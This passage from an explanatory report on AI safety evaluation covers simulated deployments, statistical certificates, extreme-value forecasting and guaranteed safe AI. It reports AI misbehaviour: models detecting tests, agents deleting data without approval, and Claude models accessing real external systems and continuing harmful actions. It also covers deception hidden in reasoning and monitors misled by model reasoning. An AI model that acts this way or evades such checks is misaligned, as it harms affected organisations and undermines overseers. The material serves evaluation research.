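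Replaying a real conversation removes many clues that the model is being tested, because a person wrote the request. But it cannot supply dangerous situations that no user has yet put to a model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes ways to combine real surroundings with invented tasks. One method, LURE, replays a real session of an AI agent and adds a test request at the end. Another, DISH, runs the model inside the software that agents use in practice. Even if the surroundings are convincing, an unusual request can still reveal the test.

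### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next input depends on what its tools return, so replaying its work requires a response to every command. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model produce the responses. They gave this second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to network services.

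To check the result, they gave pairs of real and simulated sessions from OpenAI staff to a judge based on GPT-5.4. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a different judge might still be able to distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones.

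OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 runs by Astra and 73 by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The close match between real and simulated conversations for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for newer models doing longer work. OpenAI also tracked a related measure, how often a model reasons about being graded or monitored, and found almost identical rates in real and simulated sessions.

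When OpenAI considered only the tasks in which neither model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that the models expressed therefore does not explain the difference, but they could have been aware without saying so. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, whose tasks differ from those of its customers.

### What past conversations leave out

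The forecasts for ChatGPT do not cover all of its traffic. The team left out all Temporary Chats and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded conversations with attached files, employees' conversations, the product for large businesses, the coding agent Codex, and outside software that calls the models directly. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could contain more of the dangerous cases. All the excluded traffic belongs to P(input outside X) in the inequality for the failure rate in use.

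The simulation also replaces only one answer, so in a long conversation the earlier answers still come from the old model. A new model that would gradually weaken its own safeguards over 50 messages might still respond well at the end of a conversation that a better-behaved model had conducted. The team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several answers in a row, but it describes those experiments as preliminary. For emotional reliance, one of the concerns of 2025, the real rate for GPT-5.4 was three times as high as predicted.

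Sycophancy is not among the 20 categories. The automated search for new misbehaviour could find it only if the auditing model classifies excessive agreement as a fault. Using real conversations solves the problem of choosing prompts, but testers still have to decide what to look for in the answers. The A/B test in 2025 had the same weakness.

Some kinds of deception are hard to count even when the team knows about them. A grader may need to read the model's written reasoning to see that the model doubted something it presented as true. If future models reveal less in their written reasoning, the recorded rate of deception could fall even if the models are no more honest.

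Old conversations also give little evidence about new abilities. If a new model can make purchases and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few requests to buy anything. People may also bring harder problems to a more capable model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer could write prompts for the new ability, but would have to guess how people will use it.

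Even if the stream of conversations did not change, a test built from it would miss the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, and it still uses deliberately difficult tests for rarer failures.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Only the developer has the recent conversations that the method needs. To see whether outsiders could manage without them, the team tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. (This is Wenting Zhao, not the first author of the paper on scenario-based testing.)

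The team had the newer models answer prefixes from 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning, and when the graders worked without it, the average error for the deception categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference was not statistically significant.

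WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and that 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such a collection contains little that could expose safeguards weakening over a long conversation, and little work with tools. In the six categories most closely connected with tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

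Public prompts do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. They compared the resulting ranking of models with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

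Everyday faults may be a good guide to more dangerous behaviour, or Petri's overall score may itself mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

How accurately WildChat predicts real rates is known only for OpenAI's models, because the check required OpenAI's private records. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict rates more accurately for those models than for others. Other companies could test this by running the same comparison on their own traffic, as Williams and colleagues encourage.

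## What a clean result over a sample of prompts can certify

A tester who draws prompts at random from a known distribution can bound the failure rate over that distribution at a stated confidence level. Researchers call such a bound a statistical certificate, and the rule of three gives one when the sample contains no failures. Sampling suits language models because the requirements usually concern meaning, such as whether an answer is biased. Formal verification often cannot handle such requirements because, as *Science of Safe AI* explains, they typically have no analytical form. Sampling also works on models whose weights are secret, since the tester only has to send prompts and read the answers.

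### A certificate for gender bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certify how often a model gives unbiased answers to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. For gender, they proceed as follows:

1. Take an unfinished sentence about a profession from BOLD, a public data set. Write two prompts that ask the model to complete it, one about a man and one about a woman.
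2. Draw a prefix at random and put it in front of both prompts. In the simplest version, the prefix is a string of tokens of fixed length, each drawn with equal probability from the model's vocabulary.
3. Give both prompts to the model. An automatic detector decides whether the two answers show bias.
4. Repeat with 50 independent prefixes, count the unbiased pairs, and calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

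The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, gives a range that contains the true rate of unbiased pairs with at least the stated confidence. If all n sampled pairs are unbiased, the 95% range runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1. For n = 50, the lower end is 0.929.

The team did this for 250 sentences and averaged the ends of the 250 ranges. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the average was 0.93 to 1.0, which is the best result 50 samples can give. That range still allows biased answers for up to 7% of prefixes. Raising the lower end to 0.999 would take almost 3,700 prefixes without a biased pair.

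The same method gives very different results when the prefixes come from another distribution. In a second version, the team kept the sentences and the number of samples the same but assembled the prefixes at random from pieces of known jailbreaks. The average range fell from 0.92–1.0 to 0.22–0.42 for Mistral-7B and to 0.80–0.96 for GPT-4.

Neither certificate estimates how often users receive biased answers, because people don't type random tokens before a question and most don't use jailbreaks. The random-token certificate does not cover the same two prompts without a prefix, because the sampling never produces them. The team tested those prompts separately and found Mistral-7B's answers unbiased every time.

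The certificate also depends on the bias detector, which agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases. A model can receive a good certificate by refusing to answer, as GPT-4, Claude and the Llama models sometimes did.

### When a certificate carries over to real use

Suppose no prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the test distribution. Then

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test distribution.

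Suppose testers have certified a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in testing. If c is 20, the failure rate in use is at most 2%. If users send prompts that the test distribution cannot produce, c is infinite and the certificate gives no bound.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point with an extreme case, in which all failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that contains nearly all real use. For example, a model might fail on every prompt in one language, which accounts for one in 100,000 test prompts but half of the prompts in some country. A test of 520 prompts would almost certainly show no failures, but the model would fail on half of the prompts it received in that country.

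Kaur also compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The collections therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

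A distribution of prompts can look realistic and still have the wrong frequencies. *Lumos* (2025) describes a certificate for medical questions of the form "which drug treats this disease and is unsafe with that one?" Sampling starts with a drug in a medical database and follows its links to diseases, so how often a disease comes up depends on the database, not on how often doctors or patients ask about it.

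Certificates for whole conversations have a further complication. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, started from harmful goals in HarmBench and collected 100 related but milder questions for each. They then defined several ways of stringing these questions into conversations. For each goal and each way, they drew 50 conversations and had another model judge whether any answer gave away the harmful information. The following are median 95% ranges for the share of conversations that did so, for the goals concerning cybercrime:

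| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Chain of related questions | Next question depends on whether the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The random questions were the hardest of these tests for DeepSeek-R1 and the easiest for Claude Sonnet 4, so testing only on them would exaggerate the gap between the two models. In the last column, later prompts depend on the model's earlier replies, so the same rule produces a different distribution of prompts for each model. The figures also apply only to conversations built to extract harmful information, so they are not rates for ordinary users.

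A certificate can also show that a model is bad. *BEAVER* (2025) used 300 independent prompts per task and calculated firm limits on the probability of a bad output for each prompt. It certified with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy distribution were risky.

### A certificate that names its source

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) are unusually careful to state what their certificates cover. The judges are language models that classify prompts or other models' answers as safe or unsafe, and each certificate puts an upper bound on how often a judge disagrees with human labels.

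The ordinary formulas assume that nobody used the test sample to train the model, which means setting aside labelled data. PAC-Bayes methods allow the same data for training and certification, but add a penalty for how much the judge could have learned from the data by heart. The researchers measure this by the number of bits, b, needed to write down the changes that training made to the judge. In a simple version of the bound, with 95% confidence,

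true error rate ≤ error rate on the sample + √[(b · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n].

Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, but this formula shows why small changes help. In one of their set-ups, training adjusts only 32 numbers, and the changes take about 90 bits to record. The penalty is then about 20 percentage points with 792 examples and about one point with 300,567. On the larger data set, the changes made by a standard fine-tuning method take at least 800,000 bits to record, so the penalty is at least 96 points and the bound is useless.

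The paper lists where the answers in each data set came from:

| Data set | Examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | Alpaca-7B |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | No answers, since the judge sees only prompts |
| Egida | 792 | A mixture of ten open-weight models |

Each certificate holds only for that source and that distribution of prompts. If a company changes the monitored model, its system prompt, the way it samples answers or the mix of prompts, it needs a new certificate. The Egida certificate covers the ten models as a mixture and does not apply to any one of them individually. For BeaverTails, the researchers' most compact judges have certified error rates of at most 16.9–22.6%, depending on the base model. Those figures concern answers by Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, so a company cannot rely on them to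 monitor a current model. Once somebody has collected and labelled a sample, recomputing a certificate takes only one pass over it.

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

A clean result may be weak evidence even when the prompts come from the right distribution. Kaur calculates how weak by comparing two possible harm rates, p and a lower rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, for example, the comparison is between p and half of p.

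If n prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ at the higher rate and (1 − rp)ⁿ at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ,

which for small p is close to e^(−np(1−r)). To bring this factor down to τ, the tester needs about

n = −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

prompts. Shifting the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) with p = 1% and r = 0.5 takes about 2.3/0.005, or 460 prompts. Each time p falls by a factor of ten, the test has to be ten times as large.

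AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose a tester initially considers the two rates equally likely and then sees a clean result:

| Higher rate p | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 49.9% | 460,514 |

A clean result over 500 sampled prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would probably have failed about five times. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 0.001%, because a model with that rate would pass nearly as often as one that never fails.

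When one possible failure rate is twice another, a single failure in 520 prompts can favour either, depending on how high the rates are. If the higher rate is 0.001%, one failure nearly doubles the odds of that rate over the lower one. If the higher rate is 1%, one failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five failures.

How small τ should be depends on the stakes. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it should require τ = 0.01. This takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

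Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest practical test. With r = 0.5, a clean test of that size cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The 100,000 limit is an assumption, and OpenAI's simulated deployments used about 200,000 answers per model, but doubling the test only halves the threshold rate. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The calculation supports this for tests that draw prompts blindly, but it applies less clearly to tests that can tell safe and unsafe models apart in fewer attempts.

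### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, using only each suite's prompt count and assumed harm rates, without running any models. Five of the suites are XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and SafetyBench (2,100 in the version used).

One standard is that a model with a given harm rate should have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt in a suite. For a harm rate of 1%, this takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes almost 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has. A model that causes harm once in a thousand prompts would pass every prompt in AdvBench 59% of the time and every prompt in StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

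Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, the chance would be 23%.

The audit does not rank the suites by quality. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a harm rate means little for either. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims about safety.

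### What counts as one trial, and as a failure

The formulas count independent prompts, but authors of test suites often write many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so they add little evidence. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. With families of ten and ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274. With families of 25, they are worth about 153. The first figure is already below the 299 needed at a harm rate of 1%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the families where it matters. A clean result makes this difficult, because ρ cannot be estimated from a run in which every answer passed.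 The tester has to take it from another model or assume a cautious value.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But the company had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate per answer matters most to users, and readers cannot calculate it from the report. Kaur reviewed nine such reports from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine reports gave the information needed to correct for related prompts.

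When an expert adapts each message to the previous answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A campaign can still provide far more evidence than a hundred fixed prompts. Kaur gives an example in which a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are invented. To measure the team's success rate against unsafe models, developers would have to have it attack a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that they almost never report doing so.

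The scoring rule matters as much as the number of trials, because a clean result only limits the rate of failures that the scoring rule recognises. By the rule of three, 520 clean prompts put an upper limit of about 0.6% on that rate. If the scoring rule misses half of the failures, the limit on the real failure rate is about 1.2%.

Usually the tester knows only the judge's overall error rate. Every failure is then either one that the judge flags or one that it gets wrong, so

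true failure rate ≤ rate of flagged answers + judge's error rate.

If the judge's certified error rate were 17%, the lowest in Lamb and colleagues' range for BeaverTails, a clean result could not support a limit on the failure rate below 17%, however many prompts the tester ran. The judge may miss serious failures much less often than that, but showing this would require a certificate that covers only missed failures.

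### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a clean sample gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the lower limit is zero. A clean sample therefore cannot show whether failures are rare or impossible. A tester can learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in a single answer. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. For most of their experiments, they chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens. This takes one pass through the model,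 whereas estimating such a small probability by repeated sampling would take millions of answers.

They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. It relies on the fact that the largest values in a sample tend to follow one of a few patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

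ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line with these values at its two ends, from which the tester extrapolates:

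| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability | −ln p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | fitted |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | fitted |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | 6.1 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 4.1 | forecast |

With one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the test would almost certainly be clean. But the forecast implies that among 100,000 prompts, one will succeed about once in 60 attempts.

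Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further, but they are too imprecise to show that a model meets a strict limit. They also come without a confidence level.

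The longest extrapolations covered almost three orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but they could not check this because they would have had to generate that many prompts.

The method fails if the sample contains no prompts of the riskiest kind. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 has an unusual format that always defeats the safeguards. A sample of 1,000 would miss the format 98% of the time, and the other prompts' scores would show no sign of it. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The researchers did not study what happens when the distribution changes, or when attackers adjust their prompts to the model's answers.

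### Testing more of the risky prompts

Another way to find rare failures is to test risky prompts more often than they occur and then re-weight the results, as in the earlier example of driving in rain. Suppose 1% of real prompts concern risky subjects, and the model fails on one in 200 of these and one in a million of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then about 51 per million, so a random sample of 10,000 real prompts has a 60% chance of containing no failures.

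Suppose the tester instead draws 5,000 risky prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones. The risky half should produce about 25 failures and the ordinary half none. Weighting each half by its share of real use gives

0.01 × 25/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/5,000 = 50 per million,

which is very close to the truth. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Importance sampling extends the idea to individual inputs. The tester draws each input x with some probability q(x), and multiplies any failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how likely the input is in real use.

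Nobody can calculate how likely a user is to type a particular prompt, so testers generally have to work with groups of prompts whose shares they can count in records of real conversations. But the probability of a model's answer can be calculated, so Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling of answers as a way to measure small elicitation probabilities with less compute.

Mistakes in the assumed shares carry over directly to the estimate. If risky subjects make up 2% of prompts and the tester assumes 1%, the estimate will be about half of what it should be. Failures that the tester did not expect are a worse problem. A single failure among the 5,000 ordinary prompts would raise the estimate from 50 to 248 per million. If the method for picking out risky prompts works only in English, risky prompts in other languages will count as ordinary, and the sample may contain none of them.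 The weights are also unreliable against attackers.

Oversampling also improves the upper limit less than it improves the estimate. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 600 per million among such prompts. A plain random sample of 10,000 with no failures would have given a limit of 300 per million for all prompts. To certify a low overall rate from the oversampled test, the tester would need separate evidence that ordinary prompts are safe.

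## Proposals to prove general-purpose AI safe in an open world

Sampling prompts can show that bad answers are rare, but it cannot rule out a catastrophic one. It also examines only the answer, although the harm depends on what happens next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to prove claims about the consequences. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Another, Sanjit Seshia, had warned in 2017 that it may be impossible even to define all the variables of a car's environment. The paper argues that tests are not enough for powerful AI, because the inputs in use may differ from those tested and a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

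### World models as claimed sets

A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, comes with three things:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states and what the AI would observe in each, with probabilities.
2. A safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of a death within a year is below one in a million.
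3. A verifier, which calculates whether the AI meets the specification when it acts in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

A verifier can check the AI's proposed actions without analysing the inside of the AI. In one arrangement, the AI proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a small program called a gatekeeper lets the action through only if the proof is correct. Checking the proof takes little computation, even if finding it takes enormous effort.

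In this scheme, the AI's inputs are whatever the world model can generate, so nobody has to pick prompts or images. The guarantee therefore covers every sequence of observations that could follow from a permitted starting state, given the AI's actions. Sydney Katz and her colleagues did this on a small scale when they replaced TaxiNet's camera with an image generator. If a world model contains no rain, the proof doesn't cover rainy days, even if nobody deliberately left them out.

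The starting states are just as easy to overlook. The paper's formal definition omits them, but nobody can calculate a probability of harm without knowing what state the world starts in. The paper concedes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that researchers must infer from data.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned neural simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. A model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one derived soundly from the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. That would remove the choice of inputs, but few useful properties hold so universally.

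### A machine that screens orders for DNA

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens requests to synthesise DNA. It would approve a sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. The paper describes the world model in a single line, as the relationship between molecular structures and disease. For the proof to matter in practice, the model would have to include at least:

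- what the sequence produces inside a living cell, and how those products act on the body
- each route to harm, since a sequence might encode a virus or a toxin, or somebody might insert it into human cells with a gene-editing tool
- the people exposed, whose cells and immune systems differ
- what the customer does with the DNA, such as joining it to other pieces
- the machine itself, which has to make the approved sequence and nothing else

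Even with a perfect model of biology, a screening system would miss a customer who buys a virus in ten harmless-looking pieces from ten companies. Whatever the customer already has is part of the starting state, and the system cannot observe it.

### Allowing for what the model cannot predict

The proposal does not require a world model to predict everything. When a person's behaviour can't be predicted, the model can list possible behaviours without giving their probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe under all of them. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be true without being exact, and it may be enough for the proof.

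Allowing more possibilities makes the model more likely to include the truth, but it also makes safety harder to prove. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from a car's path, and the model allows them to step out at any moment at two metres per second. They could reach the path in half a second. A car that starts to brake after 0.35 seconds and slows at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that time only if it is travelling at 0.9 metres per second or less. A car proved safe in this model would have to pass every pedestrian on the pavement at less than walking pace. To let it drive faster, an engineer has to assume that pedestrians seldom step out like this, and the proof then depends on that assumption.

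The verifier can also take account of the chance that the world model is wrong. Suppose that at each step the probability of an error in the model is at most ε, and the verifier has proved the AI safe in the model for n steps. The AI is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and each step takes a second, this gives 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day, 55% for a week and practically zero for a year. The AI may well be safe for much longer than the proof can guarantee.

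The per-step error rate ε has to be estimated from observation. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million steps without an error, or about five weeks at one step a second. Conditions during those weeks also have to resemble those in the period the proof covers, but Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

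They therefore suggest monitoring the system in use, as aviation regulators do, and switching to a trusted backup when observations contradict the world model. In their driverless-car example, the backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions, and a shorter list of requirements that the car must still meet.

They also suggest proving safety for a limited period and renewing the proof before it runs out. If nobody renews it, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Renewal alone does not improve the odds, because 24 proofs of one hour, each with a probability of 99.6%, still multiply to 92% for the day. Renewal does help if engineers measure the state of the world again each time, so that each proof starts from a smaller set of states, or if they correct the model.

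Ammann describes a version with a simple, trusted controller on standby. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the simple controller could still recover from any state the AI might put the system in. If it could not, the simple controller takes over immediately. The recoverable states serve the same purpose as the forward-invariant sets described earlier. This is a good design for a power station or a vehicle, where engineers can work out which states are recoverable. It is of little use for an AI that gives advice, because a backup controller cannot undo the effect of advice that someone has already read.

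### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could guarantee that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely or that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

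Modelling many threats would require physical detail far beyond what current models can provide. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Dickson thinks only a complete simulation could predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person.

Even a complete simulation would need data on the body's initial state. Google's researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson points out that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system, yet the 2024 paper deals with it in a footnote. For a chatbot, it is also unclear whose brain to model, because a user might put the chatbot's answer in a political speech or email it to a stranger.

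Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used open-source software-testing tool, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Some of the disagreement is about what the proposal would guarantee. Dickson describes its supporters as mostly hoping to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification, replied that a specification can instead set an acceptable probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description, but the probability still holds only in the world model.

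Ammann replies that a proof of safety can use a much less detailed physical model than an exact prediction would need. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she says, it would be enough to check whether any pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into a cell. This would not require simulating a body, only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious screen.

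This is a strong reply to the claim that only a complete simulation would be enough. But it covers only one route to harm, and leaves out toxins and DNA that somebody inserts into cells artificially. It also needs a complete list of surface proteins and a method that never overlooks a dangerous pair. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

She answers the objection about starting states in the same way. A proof can begin from a range of states, since only an exact prediction needs exact measurements. But the range must contain the true state, and a wide one may include states from which no action is safe, such as one where two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other.

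Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can choose one whose results are easy to predict. A proof of safety has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them. That is an advantage over a test report that leaves its assumptions unstated. But writing assumptions down does not make them true, and Hatfield-Dodds's method of asking what could go wrong would also reveal many of them.

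The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for them, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She recommends it for fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. If an AI might hide messages in its answers, she suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, which limits it to one bit of hidden information. But few questions people ask a chatbot have only one correct answer.

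In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, which is less convincing because engineers have good reason to monitor any assumption a guarantee depends on.

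### Models that were told they had no internet access

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In July Anthropic had reported that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that they had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of it with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the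 evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not adequately modelled these conditions.

Before the tests, someone could easily have used a world model without an internet connection to prove that nothing the models did could affect a real company. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have prevented any of the incidents.

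Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, which checks the assumption directly. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of its surroundings is less dependable. When Anthropic tried one on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it classed the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

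### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the approach with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the paper. The programme planned to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in safety-critical industries. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams across the UK would take part in the applications work.

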